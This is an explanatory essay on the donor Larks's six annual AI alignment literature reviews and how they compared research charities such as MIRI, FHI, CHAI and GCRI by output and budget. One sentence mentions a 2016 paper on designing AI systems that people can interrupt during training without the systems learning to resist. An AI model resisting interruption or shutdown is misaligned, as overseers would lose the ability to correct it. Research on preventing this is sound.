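# Annual AI alignment reviews organized by research organization, and their use in charity comparison

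## What the reviews were and what donors needed from them

Between December 2016 and December 2021, a donor who writes under the name Larks published six yearly reviews of research on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Much of the field works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. The reviews covered the charities, university institutes and company teams doing the research one at a time. For each one, Larks summarized the group's papers from the past year, usually with an opinion, and then listed its spending and savings if the group would share them. Larks ended each of the first three reviews with a personal donation decision written in rot13, a simple cipher that shifts every letter thirteen places, so that readers could make up their own minds first.

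The posts appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out where a donation or a career does the most good, and on LessWrong, an older discussion site with a long interest in AI risk. Larks wrote for people who had decided to give to AI safety but did not know which organization to choose. The posts did not compare AI safety with malaria prevention or any other cause. Few of these readers could judge a proof about self-referential agents or had the weeks it would take to try. One early reader of the first edition, *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, had been debating this choice. Another pointed out that the post would also help people who had no money to give and just wanted an overview of the papers.

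In the second edition, *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks gave another reason for writing the reviews. Nick Beckstead was then both an officer at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, and the manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave away smaller donors' money. Larks thought Beckstead probably knew the subject better than Larks did, but did not want the field's health to depend on one person's judgment.

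Larks has not disclosed a real name but has shared some professional and personal background. Larks works in investment (the 2018 edition mentions a new job at a hedge fund) and did the reviews alongside that job. Larks had been a summer fellow at one of the charities under review, had once applied for a job at another, and had friends at most of the larger ones, but reported no financial ties beyond donations. In 2018 Larks listed the groups where friends worked separately from those where none did, and suggested that readers worried about bias give extra weight to the second list, though Larks also knew less about those groups. Most of the charities saw a draft of their own section before publication.

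### The six editions

Larks published each edition in December, when many donors decide on their gifts, and left that month's work for the next year's edition. Each edition therefore covers roughly December to November.

| Title | Work covered | Organizations with their own entry | Approximate length, without bibliography |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | Dec 2015 – Nov 2016 | 11 | 6,500 words |
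| *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | Dec 2016 – Nov 2017 | 6 | 5,000 words |
| *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | Dec 2017 – Nov 2018 | 18 | 17,000 words |
| *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | Dec 2018 – Nov 2019 | 18 | over 15,000 words |
| *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | Dec 2019 – Nov 2020 | not counted | not counted |
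| *2021 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | Dec 2020 – Nov 2021 | not counted | not counted |

The 2016 count leaves out one entry that three support organizations shared. The 2017 count includes an institute that had asked Larks not to assess it and received only a short notice. One of the 18 entries in 2018 is now an empty heading because the organization asked Larks, after publication, to remove the text. The 2019 count leaves out three grantmaking funds, which Larks put in a separate section. The first edition may also appear under the wrong year, because it originally had 2017 in its title and Larks still cited it that way twelve months later.

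The drop in 2017 reflects Larks's busy year at work. The jump in 2018 came from wider reading and new groups. By then Larks was saying that the field's growth made things harder for individual donors. From 2019, Larks advised against reading the post from start to finish and tagged each paper by subject so readers could search for a topic.

Seven organizations recur throughout:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, worked mainly on the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000. It spent about $1.75 million in 2016 and $7.5 million in 2020.
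- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 and which closed in 2024, mixed technical work with strategy and studied other threats to human survival too.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. It opened in August 2016 and is best known for work on how a machine can infer people's preferences from their behavior.
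- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge, covers a range of catastrophic risks and spends part of its effort on governments.
- The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which Seth Baum and Tony Barrett set up in 2011, has no central office. It wrote a great deal on a very small budget, about $170,000 in 2016.
- Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit under Andreas Stuhlmüller, ran experiments on splitting hard questions into small steps that a person can check.
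- AI Impacts, Katja Grace's small group in Berkeley, gathered evidence on when advanced AI might arrive and how suddenly. MIRI handled its finances.

### What donors had before 2016

Donors could already find opinions on individual charities. The most thorough came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2016 it assessed MIRI, made many criticisms, and then gave MIRI $500,000. Larks read the verdict as equivocal, because Open Philanthropy could have given more but most applicants should expect to get nothing.

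Larks had two complaints about that assessment. The first was about independence. After reading the disclosures, Larks remarked that analysts would not normally live in the same house as the people they assess, or date their coworkers. Larks's own listed friendships are a milder case of the same problem, but in a field this small it would be hard to find a knowledgeable reviewer without any. The second complaint, which matters more for a donor, was that the assessment did not compare a gift to MIRI with a gift to anyone else. A foundation with billions of dollars can assess charities one at a time and fund each one that meets some standard. But someone with $5,000 needs to know whether MIRI is a better use of it than FHI, and a grant to MIRI is weak evidence of that unless the funder also looked closely at FHI.

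Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at FHI, had also published his reasons for donating to MIRI. He wrote little about the alternatives, and Larks noted that an FHI employee could not properly have donated to FHI, so the choice of MIRI was almost no evidence of how the two compared. Two Open Philanthropy staff, Beckstead and Daniel Dewey, published suggestions for individual donors at about the time the first Larks review came out. But as far as Larks knew, nobody had directly compared the organizations.

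### Two borrowed models

Larks compared the job to the work of GiveWell and of securities analysts. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses published research and cost estimates to recommend global health charities to the public. Securities analysts study companies and advise investors on which shares to buy. Both compare many candidates for people who lack the time to do it themselves, and both weigh results against cost.

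Larks based these requests to charities on the investment model. In 2016 Larks asked each charity to publish a short document every December with its goals for the coming year, a frank account of how it had done against its previous goals, its headcount, and a simple table of three years' income and spending plus a projection. Larks also borrowed the idea of the roadshow, in which a company's managers travel to meet investors and take their questions. Because a special tour would cost too much, Larks suggested that senior researchers hold an informal evening for donors when they were already in New York or London.

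Neither model could provide a unit of measurement for AI safety research. GiveWell can estimate how many deaths a distribution of mosquito nets prevents because researchers have run trials and counted, and an analyst can measure a company's profits. AI safety research is supposed to lower the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened, and nobody can observe that probability before or after a paper comes out. Reviewers may also never find out that they overrated a theorem, while an analyst who overrates a company will eventually see disappointing earnings.

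So Larks read the papers and judged them on several criteria, such as how much new insight a paper added or how far it advanced a problem that someone will eventually have to solve. These criteria can favor different organizations. In 2016 Larks was more confident that FHI's work would prove useful, since it addressed the problem more directly, but thought MIRI's work was less likely to be done by anyone else, and more vital if MIRI's picture of the future was right. The two had spent similar sums, roughly $1.4 million and $1.75 million. If the benefits could have been measured in life-years or profits, Larks could have combined both considerations into a single figure and divided it by the budget. Instead Larks had to weigh them intuitively, and admitted in both 2017 and 2018 to having failed again to make the choice scientific.

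### Average and marginal dollars

Larks's stated aim was to judge each organization's output for the year and compare it with its budget. That gives average cost-effectiveness, the output per dollar already spent. But a new donation can only fund future work, so donors need to know marginal cost-effectiveness, the extra output that the next dollar would produce, which can differ a lot from the average.

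In an invented example where all papers are equally valuable, a charity called Elm spent $2,000,000 last year and published 20 papers, an average of $100,000 each. Another charity, Harbor, spent $300,000 and published two, an average of $150,000 each, so Elm looks better on average.

Now suppose a donor has $150,000 to give. Elm has already hired the best people it could find, and the extra money would produce half a paper, a marginal cost of $300,000 per paper. Harbor would use it to bring a half-time researcher up to full time and produce one and a half papers, at $100,000 each. Harbor now ranks ahead of Elm, reversing the earlier order.

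The ranking can flip again after accounting for replaceability, the probability $p$ that someone else would have done the same work anyway. A charity that adds $n$ papers has then added only about $n(1-p)$. Suppose Elm works on a problem that almost nobody else would work on, with $p = 0.1$, while Harbor's topic interests every software company, with $p = 0.8$. Elm's half paper counts as 0.45, or about $333,000 per paper. Harbor's one and a half count as 0.3, or $500,000 per paper.

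The last factor is runway, the time an organization's cash and pledged money would last at its planned spending. Elm has $6,000,000 and plans to spend $2,000,000 a year, so its runway is three years and a new gift may go unspent for most of that time. Harbor has $150,000 and plans to spend $300,000 a year, which gives it six months. If Harbor would otherwise close, the gift also preserves the two papers a year that Harbor already produces, so the calculation above understates the gift's effect.

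These same issues come up in the reviews, with real charities and much vaguer numbers. Larks rated most of MIRI's mathematics as very hard to replace, because people who weren't worried about AI risk seemed unlikely to produce it. Manufacturers had strong reasons to work on the safety of self-driving cars themselves, so that work was very easy to replace. The gap between average and marginal output per dollar was most awkward for small groups. GCRI spent around $140,000 in 2018 and hoped to grow to about $500,000 a year, mainly to employ its three key people full time. Its output per dollar had impressed Larks for years, but Larks suspected that small organizations often do well because their founders work unusually hard for little pay, and that this advantage fades as they grow. If so, even excellent past output per dollar is a poor guide to what the next $100,000 would achieve. Larks still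 thought GCRI's plan fairly low-risk, because the money would buy more hours from people with a track record.

One way to estimate what new donations would achieve is to look at the work of the newest staff. In its 2016 assessment of MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked to focus on papers by recent hires, reasoning that new money would pay for more people like them. Larks thought this was probably a mistake and based the objection on stock analysis. A company can buy a fast-growing business and so distract investors from the decline of its old one. Similarly, a charity's new hires may be productive while its founders and early staff slow down. If the charity had hired nobody, the older staff would have had to produce more to keep it respectable, so the new hires' papers overstate what the new money achieved.

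That is a reasonable worry, and Larks suggested it might explain why a number of organizations had grown their budgets faster than their output. But the post named none of them, and a reader reasonably asked which ones Larks meant. If few organizations fit the pattern, Open Philanthropy's approach is better than Larks's for judging what an additional dollar would do, but if many do, a donor has to start from what the whole organization produces, as Larks did.

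## Why the organization was the unit of comparison

Researchers write the papers, but Larks compared the organizations that employ them. In 2016 Larks defended this choice with an example. Suppose a donor admires *Logical Induction*, a MIRI paper from that year on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The donor could give to MIRI or directly to Scott Garrabrant, the paper's lead author.

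Larks preferred the gift to MIRI for two reasons. One was that giving to organizations helps keep them accountable. The other was that if output depends only on a researcher's skill, it hardly matters which organization gets the money, as long as roughly the same people end up with jobs. A donor who worries that organizations might hire different people still has to compare organizations to judge which one hires well.

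The accountability reason is clearest across several editions. At the end of 2016, four years after its founders announced it, CSER had no research on its website, and Larks urged it to publish. A year later the website had a page of papers. In 2019 Larks still thought CSER's work was too unfocused for an AI donation, but in 2020 saw a significant improvement in its productivity and focus. GCRI had meant to expand in 2019, but Larks found that its output had fallen instead. A donor who read the entries in order could see which groups had done what they planned, though there is no evidence that CSER improved because of Larks's criticism.

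Larks also refused to credit an organization twice for the same work. *Logical Induction* had been a large part of Larks's case for MIRI in 2016. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because the paper impressed one reviewer. Larks gave MIRI no credit for the paper that year and looked at what MIRI had produced since.

### Does it matter who employs the researchers?

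Larks's other reason is valid, but it is an odd defense of a charity comparison. Suppose each researcher's output depends only on skill. The field's total output is then the sum of the outputs of everyone who has a job. If the same people have jobs wherever the donation goes, that total doesn't change, so the donor has no reason to prefer MIRI to FHI either.

In at least one case, Larks thought the conditions roughly held. The Global Priorities Project was a small policy research group in Oxford. It had become part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that shared offices with FHI. The project's notable papers that year were joint work with FHI, and their lead author belonged to both groups. Larks guessed that if all of the project's supporters gave to FHI instead, FHI might hire the project's researchers. The move would have some drawbacks, but the same people would probably write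 much the same papers.

The effect of funding Garrabrant depends on what he would otherwise be doing. MIRI already paid him, so a gift to MIRI would help pay for its next hire rather than buy more of his time. If the donor gave the money to Garrabrant instead and he stayed at MIRI, MIRI could cut his salary by the same amount and spend the savings on the next hire. The two gifts can therefore have nearly the same effect when a researcher already has a job.

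Giving to a researcher directly differs from giving to an organization when no organization has hired that researcher. A direct gift could keep the person in the field, while a gift to MIRI would pay for whoever MIRI chose. Larks's assumption that the same researchers get hired fails here, so the donor has to ask whether they can spot good people the organizations have missed. A donor who knows the person's work well might be able to, but most of Larks's readers could not. That is a better reason to give through organizations than the claim that the employer makes no difference.

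Output also depends on more than skill, since employers influence what people work on. In 2016 MIRI announced that it would spend more of its time on problems closer to mainstream machine learning. Larks thought this might be a mistake, because other researchers could do that work more easily and it seemed to lie outside MIRI's expertise. A donor who gave to MIRI because they admired *Logical Induction* would also have been funding the new plan. A year later, Larks concluded that the published work had changed direction less than expected, but there had still been a risk of a larger change, and donors can only assess that risk by looking at the organization.

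### Brilliant people and good talkers

In 2019 Larks added a different argument, aimed at funders in the San Francisco Bay Area. Larks thought many of them held a "Great Man theory" of investment, in which the main task is to find someone very clever who understands the problem. Larks worried that this gives too much money to people the funder already knows socially and to persuasive speakers, who would find it harder to exaggerate a record of finished work.

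Larks became more sympathetic to the theory over the next two editions. In 2019 it had "some merit", though Larks believed it "much less" than its supporters did. In 2020 and 2021 it had "a lot of merit", and Larks still believed it less than its supporters did, but no longer "much less". By then Larks had also noted that individual donors find it hard to fund individual researchers at all. Larks had wanted to see more grants for doctoral students but knew of few ways for a private donor to make them. From 2019 Larks planned to give instead to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and relies on its managers to judge them.

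The worry about social connections is convincing, but it applies to organizations too, because their leaders can also be good talkers and have friends among donors. The main protection for Larks's readers was the insistence on published results, and a donor could apply the same test to one researcher's papers. The practical obstacle is therefore the stronger of the two points for someone with a few thousand dollars to give.

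### New groups and track records

Judging organizations by past output is unfair to new ones, as Larks admitted in every edition. A group that started in October has no output to judge in December, even if its later work will be good.

In 2016 Larks favored waiting before funding new groups. Many already had enough money to run for a few years, so donors could see what research they produced and then decide. The clearest example was CHAI, which had more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy and other backers. Larks expected good work from it but saw no reason to add money yet, because if CHAI could not produce much with that sum, more was unlikely to help. By 2019 Larks was impressed enough by CHAI's output to plan another donation to it.

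From 2017 Larks had a more general rule, based on how companies raise money. A startup first raises money from people who know the founders and the business well, and sells shares to the public later, when it has accounts that strangers can check. Larks thought research charities should be funded the same way, first by people who know them well, with the wider public joining as evidence builds up. On this view, it is appropriate for a public review to favor older groups. In 2019 Larks narrowed the claim, calling this the right approach for donors who are not closely connected to the groups.

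CHAI is an easy case for the rule because it had a well-known founder and plenty of money. The rule is harder on a group with neither, which may close before it has a record to show if nobody who knows its founders is rich. The rule also leaves decisions about new groups to the people most exposed to the social bias that Larks feared. Larks partly addressed this problem by advising even well-connected donors to rely more on past results.

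Some evidence supports caution about new groups. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are big Orgs better than individuals/small orgs at achieving things?* quoted a grantmaker who was disappointed to find that grants to people with recognizable credentials usually did better than bets on small startups. This is only one funder's experience, and because credentials belong partly to the person, it supports using track records more clearly than preferring organizations.

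In 2016, Larks raised another objection to waiting, which was that funding might have a threshold. Perhaps $6 million would let a new institute hire a critical mass of excellent people and $5.9 million would not. If so, weak results at $5.9 million would not be evidence against giving the institute more, and the last $100,000 would be worth more than all the money before it.

This matters most when donors know where the threshold is. Suppose an institute would produce research of value $V$ once its funding passed some level, and nothing below that. A donor with $10,000 knows only that the level is equally likely to be anywhere in the next $1,000,000. The gift has a 1% chance of carrying the institute past it, so its expected value is $0.01V$, the same as if every dollar in the range bought an equal share of $V$. A founder or close adviser may know that two more hires would get the institute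 past the threshold, and can act on that. An outsider usually can't, which fits Larks's view that early money should come from people with close knowledge.

### The newest staff

Open Philanthropy's interest in papers by MIRI's recent hires was a partial move toward judging individual researchers instead of organizations. Larks objected that productive newcomers can hide a decline among older staff. Suppose a charity's five researchers write ten papers a year in total. The charity hires two more, who write two papers each, while the original five's output falls to eight. The charity's output has risen by two papers a year, but someone who looks only at the newcomers' work would see a gain of four.

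The average for the whole staff doesn't measure that gain either. Twelve papers from seven people is about 1.7 each, while the expansion added one paper per hire. To measure the gain, a donor has to compare the charity before and after it grew, using at least two years of records for the same organization. A series of annual reviews can provide those records.

In 2016 Larks thought that people other than the founders had done the best work at both MIRI and FHI, and took this as a good sign that neither organization still depended on its founders' drive. But a donor would see the same pattern if the founders were slowing down. And if later arrivals were doing the best work, Open Philanthropy had a good reason to read their papers closely.

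### The case for following people

The best argument for judging researchers rather than organizations is that researchers change jobs, so a donor impressed by an organization's past papers may be admiring the work of someone who has left. Jessica Taylor, whose research Larks had liked, left MIRI in 2017. In 2020 Larks was a little concerned about CHAI because Rohin Shah, a very strong contributor, was leaving. That December a group of senior researchers, several of whom later founded Anthropic, left OpenAI.

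Larks sometimes also considered what an organization's researchers had done elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had been part of FHI and became a separate organization in 2021, so it had no record of its own. Larks sensibly relied on its researchers' earlier work at FHI, which Larks thought had been quite good, and presumed that this would continue even though GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, was taking a job at DeepMind.

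A donor who knows a researcher personally may also have better information than any outside reviewer. A commenter on the forum post *Consider giving money to people not projects* argued that people who give to talented acquaintances know far more about them and have no middlemen to pay. Larks would see the same closeness as a source of bias. Both can be true, and which matters more depends on how well the donor can judge the work, which varies widely among donors.

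From 2020 Larks conceded something to this view by asking each organization whether anyone significant had joined or left recently. Organizations were much more willing to announce arrivals than departures, and FHI shared nothing about either in 2021. That year Larks also asked organizations which other group they would most like to see funded, partly to draw on what they knew about the quality of other groups' people. Larks warned that the answers might favor groups that were already well known and socially central.

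### Does output follow the person or the workplace?

Donors should base their giving on individual researchers if good researchers do equally good work anywhere. But if the workplace strongly affects the quality of their work, their past papers are partly the employer's achievement. Larks cited no studies of how much the workplace matters, but economists and sociologists have measured this in other fields.

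The closest field is academic computer science. *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) studied 2,453 faculty members at all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. It compared 359 pairs of professors of similar age, gender and subfield who worked at similarly prestigious departments but had doctorates from places that differed in prestige. The professors with the more prestigious doctorates published no more than their counterparts in their first five years on the job.

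The researchers then compared 194 pairs of professors with similarly prestigious doctorates and similar publication counts before their first faculty job. On average, the professor in the more prestigious department published 5.1 more papers over the next five years. Way and colleagues found little sign in earlier output that better departments had simply picked better people. A department ten places higher in the ranking hired people who had written only 0.28 more papers in the five years before they arrived. Prestigious departments also did not get rid of more of their junior faculty. The most likely remaining explanation is that something about these departments helps people publish. Professors published more in larger departments and in those with more doctoral students per professor.

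The study can't rule out that hiring committees notice qualities missing from the data, such as charisma or the strength of a reference letter. It also counts papers without measuring their quality, which makes it a poor fit for Larks's purpose. The result probably applies best to CHAI, which is part of a large university with many doctoral students, and less well to MIRI, which had none. Still, when a donor picks researchers by their publication lists, some of the output on those lists is probably due to the researchers' departments.

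Even so, the professor at the more prestigious department came out ahead in only 57.4% of pairs. If the gaps within pairs roughly follow a bell curve, that rate and the average gap of 5.1 papers imply a standard deviation of about 27 papers. So the workplace effect was real but small compared with the other factors that separated two similar-looking people, including luck.

That helps make sense of a study that seems to point the other way. Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues (2021) used 37 years of US patent records in *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* The data covered more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies, according to a summary from NYU Stern, where two of them work. They estimated that inventors' own abilities and experience were five to ten times as important as the firm's capabilities in explaining why some inventors produced more than others.

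This is the best evidence for judging people, and it comes from a much larger sample than the computer science study. But all the inventors worked for companies. If most large companies provide similar laboratories and patent lawyers, the choice of company will explain little of the variation among inventors, even if few of them could manage without a company. The estimate is therefore more useful for choosing whom to hire than for deciding whether to pay someone to work alone.

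Research on securities analysts, the profession Larks took as his model, comes closer to that second question. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, tracked star analysts who changed employers. In an earlier version, Groysberg and Nanda described the data as covering analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. On average, the stars' performance dropped immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The drop was largest for those who moved to weaker firms or moved alone. Analysts who took teammates with them or went to a stronger firm showed no significant decline.

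Mathematicians may depend on their employers less than analysts do, so a donor can learn little about AI safety from the size of the drop. The difference between moving alone and moving with colleagues is more useful. GovAI left FHI as a group, so Larks had some reason to expect its work to stay good. Garrabrant wrote *Logical Induction* with four co-authors, and a donor who paid him to leave MIRI and work alone would have been funding only one of the five.

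## How papers were selected and credited to one organization

*Logical Induction* was easy to credit, and Larks credited it entirely to MIRI. Most papers were harder because, as Larks noted in 2016, nearly every paper in the field had several authors, often from different organizations. To compare the organizations, Larks had to decide which kinds of work to count and which organizations to credit for shared papers.

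### A standard entry

Entries in the later editions follow a fixed order, and GCRI's entry for 2021 is typical. It begins with when GCRI started, who founded it and which risks it studies. Staff changes come next. GCRI had hired Andrea Owe as a research associate, and Robert de Neufville had just left. The main part has a paragraph on each of six pieces of work, including a survey of projects that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) and a statement condemning the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

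Some of these paragraphs are a single sentence. For papers of more interest, Larks explains the main idea, raises objections and sometimes admits to not following a step. Each paragraph ends with a subject tag. Larks generally did not check the proofs, and trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly.

After the reviews, most entries list papers that the organization's researchers worked on but someone elsewhere led. Larks gives only the titles of these papers because each paper gets one review, under its first author's organization. If the first author belonged to none of the organizations, the review goes in a general section near the end. That section includes two papers that Peter Cihon wrote with Seth Baum and others, with a note that GCRI researchers were among the authors.

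The entry ends with GCRI's finances and a donation link. GCRI spent $300,000 in 2020 and $415,000 in 2021, and planned to spend about $350,000 in 2022. It had about $600,000 in cash and pledges, or 1.7 years of runway.

### Which work counted

Each edition covered papers from December to the following November. FHI's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, on how to infer what people want from their flawed behavior, therefore counted for 2016 although it came out in December 2015. Anthropic's first publication missed the 2021 cutoff by one day, and Larks deferred it to the next year's review, which never appeared.

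The reviews select papers by publication date, which can be long after the work was done. This disadvantages young groups and groups that wait for peer review. Larks had criticized CSER for its lack of published research. In the 2017 comments, CSER's former sole employee replied that its first researcher had arrived only in autumn 2015, so CSER had been doing research for about a year at the time of the 2016 review. The reply added that it would have been difficult for new researchers to get papers through peer review in that time.

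Small groups' measured output also varies more from year to year. If a group writes three papers a year and a journal delays one by a few weeks, a third of its output can move into the next edition. GCRI partly attributed its low output in 2019 to timing. Larks hoped that output was steady enough from year to year for the method to work, and tried to point out cases where it wasn't.

Within the window, Larks concentrated on papers and gave much less weight to events and outreach, partly because Larks could not tell whose outreach had caused the rapid growth of interest in AI safety. Larks also believed that progress depended on persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work would persuade them better than popular or political campaigns.

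Judging an organization by its papers can miss its other work, as Larks found with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston charity. Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million to distribute, and in 2016 Larks tried to judge it by the research it funded. After reading more than 26 of those papers, Larks decided that this was the wrong test, because FLI's main achievement was probably building consensus, for example by getting leading AI researchers to sign an open letter on safety. Larks thought FLI had plausibly helped make the cause respectable but could not estimate how much.

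Workshops raise a similar problem. In 2017 Larks was wary of crediting CSER for its workshops, reasoning that good ones should lead to papers, which a reviewer can judge. But the authors' employers then get the credit for those papers. A MIRI-sponsored workshop led to a paper on self-modifying AI by Tom Everitt and colleagues at the Australian National University (ANU). Larks mentioned the paper under MIRI but doubted that the workshop deserved much credit, because ANU was producing a lot of good work anyway.

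The preference for papers affected MIRI most in 2017. When Larks asked for its main achievements that year, MIRI pointed to posts on an online forum for research on agent foundations, the mathematics of ideal agents. Three of the posts were about agents that predict each other, so that each agent's choice depends on its model of the other. The posts framed the search for a stable arrangement as a fixed-point problem, which means finding a point that a mathematical operation leaves unchanged.

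Larks found the posts interesting but considered them work in progress, and gave most organizations credit only for finished work. Larks accepted that MIRI might reasonably avoid the slow process of academic peer review, but thought it should still write up its results as papers, because otherwise donors and newcomers would struggle to judge them. Counting only papers made 2017 look like a less productive year for MIRI, whereas including the posts would have made it look much more productive and suggested that its research might even be speeding up. Larks decided to wait for the papers before reviewing the work, but still gave MIRI one of Larks's larger donations that December.

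Larks did not keep to this rule, though it was reasonable for readers who could not follow the posts. Even in 2017, Larks praised a book and an essay by Yudkowsky in the MIRI entry. By 2021, only one of the four pieces reviewed under MIRI was a paper. The others were two online discussions and a prize announcement. All three pieces reviewed for the Alignment Research Center, a new group under Paul Christiano, were blog posts. A donor comparing MIRI's 2017 and 2021 entries therefore needs to allow for the looser standard in 2021.

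### Who gets credit for a shared paper

Larks set out the rules for credit in 2016. He gave priority to the first author's organization, because in most academic fields the first author has done most of the work and contributions drop off sharply after that. If an author belonged to both a university and an organization focused on catastrophic risk, Larks credited the risk organization. When someone had ties to two risk organizations, he used his judgment. For example, he credited Stuart Armstrong's work to FHI, not MIRI.

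How well the first rule works depends on the field, since economists, as Larks pointed out, usually list authors alphabetically. In 2021 Larks put *AI and Shared Prosperity*, by Katya Klinova and Anton Korinek, in the general section, with a note that GovAI researchers were among the authors. Their names are in alphabetical order, which may have nothing to do with who did more. If Korinek, an economist, did at least half the work, GovAI should have received more of the credit.

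Larks also made exceptions to the first-author rule. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) is about designing AI systems that people can interrupt during training without the systems learning to resist. Larks's bibliography lists Laurent Orseau of DeepMind first and Armstrong second, but Larks reviewed the paper under FHI, as one of Armstrong's, and later described it as a collaboration between FHI and DeepMind. DeepMind had no entry that year, so the rule would have left the paper out of the comparison.

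That year Larks also printed the same review of some joint policy papers under both FHI and the Global Priorities Project. Larks named Owen Cotton-Barratt as the papers' lead author, though he was third of three authors on one of them.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) was harder to fit to the rules. The problem arises when agents learn about each other by updating probabilities. An agent can only learn what the others are doing if it starts by giving their actual behavior some probability above zero, which is the "grain of truth". This is hard to arrange when the agents are all reasoning about each other, because each must be able to model the others and also be something the others can model. The paper describes a class of agents that all give each other some probability above zero.

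Larks considered "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" one of the five most valuable papers of the year. Its first author, Jan Leike, had been at ANU, and his co-authors, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, were at MIRI. Under the first-author rule the paper belonged to ANU, which had no entry in 2016. Larks reviewed it under MIRI and gave MIRI "partial credit", without saying how much. Larks also noted that some of the underlying ideas came from Christiano, who was by then at OpenAI. The paper was one reason for Larks's optimism about FHI's future work, because Leike had since joined DeepMind and become affiliated with FHI.

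### Three ways to count the same paper

People who measure research output have several standard ways to credit a paper to institutions. In first-author counting, the first author's institution gets all the credit. In full counting, every institution with at least one author gets credit for a whole paper. In fractional counting, the institutions share the credit for one paper, and an institution with $k$ of the $n$ authors usually gets $k/n$.

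The choice of which organization to credit can matter a lot when a paper's authors work at different ones. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes four areas where machine learning researchers could work on safety: making systems withstand unusual events and attacks, detecting hazards, giving systems the right objectives, and reducing wider dangers such as cyberattacks. Its title page lists Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt at UC Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI.

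| Paper | Institution | First-author counting | Full counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | UC Berkeley | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| | Google | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| | OpenAI | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | ANU | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| | MIRI | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

Larks reviewed *Unsolved Problems* under CHAI and noted that OpenAI researchers were also authors. Larks did not mention Google in that note, though the review said that Google and OpenAI credentials would help the paper reach mainstream researchers. The title page does not name CHAI, so going strictly by listed affiliations, CHAI would get no credit under any of the three methods. Larks's entry covered CHAI "and their associated academics", who presumably included at least one of the Berkeley authors.

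If both Berkeley researchers belonged to CHAI, CHAI would replace Berkeley in the table. If only Hendrycks did, CHAI would still get credit for the whole paper under first-author counting, but only 0.25 of a paper under fractional counting. Full counting would then credit one paper each to CHAI, Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, for a total of four.

That inflation makes full counting a poor choice for donors comparing output with budgets. The inflation is worst for papers with long author lists. OpenAI's 2021 paper on a model that writes code had 58 authors, and Larks noted that Open Philanthropy was represented among them. If one of the 58 worked there, full counting would credit Open Philanthropy with a whole paper, while fractional counting would credit it with less than 0.02 of one.

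Fractional counting avoids the inflation but discourages collaboration. If two CHAI researchers invite someone from Google to join their paper, CHAI's share falls from 1 to 0.67, even if the paper improves and the Google researcher goes on to do more safety work. Larks conceded in 2016 that a donor who wants the field to grow might see outside co-authors as a benefit, and had called Armstrong's work with Orseau an example of incredibly valuable collaboration.

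First-author counting credits each paper only once and is quick for a reviewer covering the whole field alone. But it can hide the work of organizations whose researchers often co-author papers led by others. In 2021 Larks reviewed three papers under OpenAI and listed three more that its researchers had helped to write. The list omitted a fourth co-authored paper, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, which had OpenAI co-authors according to its review under FHI. A donor who wanted to find all of OpenAI's work therefore had to search the whole post for its name.

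Larks never added up papers to produce a score, so the counting method could not decide a ranking by itself. It had more effect on which papers donors associated with which charity. Larks considered *Unsolved Problems* basically an update of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere. Larks thought the 2016 paper was arguably the best of its year but put it in the general section because none of the organizations under review had published it. The two papers had two authors in common, Schulman and Steinhardt, though the review of *Unsolved Problems* said they had one. Even so, only the later paper counted for a charity that donors could support.

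### Large groups got a sample

Larks admitted that the reviews did not cover all organizations equally. If a small organization wrote only one report, Larks would cover its entire output. But CHAI and its associated academics wrote so much that Larks reviewed only the pieces that seemed most interesting, and warned that this understated CHAI's output far more than any other organization's.

Reviewing only a group's best papers creates two opposite errors. If a center writes 30 papers and Larks reviews the best ten, someone who counts reviews will think the center produced a third of what it did. Someone who judges its average quality will rate it too highly, because the twenty weaker papers are missing. Neither error affects a group with one report. Larks recognized both effects and added that academic groups also tend to produce some less relevant work.

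The choice of papers has a large effect on cost comparisons. Larks reviewed 12 pieces under CHAI in 2021, when CHAI spent $1.25 million, or about $104,000 per piece. If Larks left out another 12 that were just as good, the real figure was half that. Ought spent $1.4 million and had one paper in its entry, which makes it look 13 times as expensive per paper as CHAI. That comparison is almost meaningless because Ought spent much of the year building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models.

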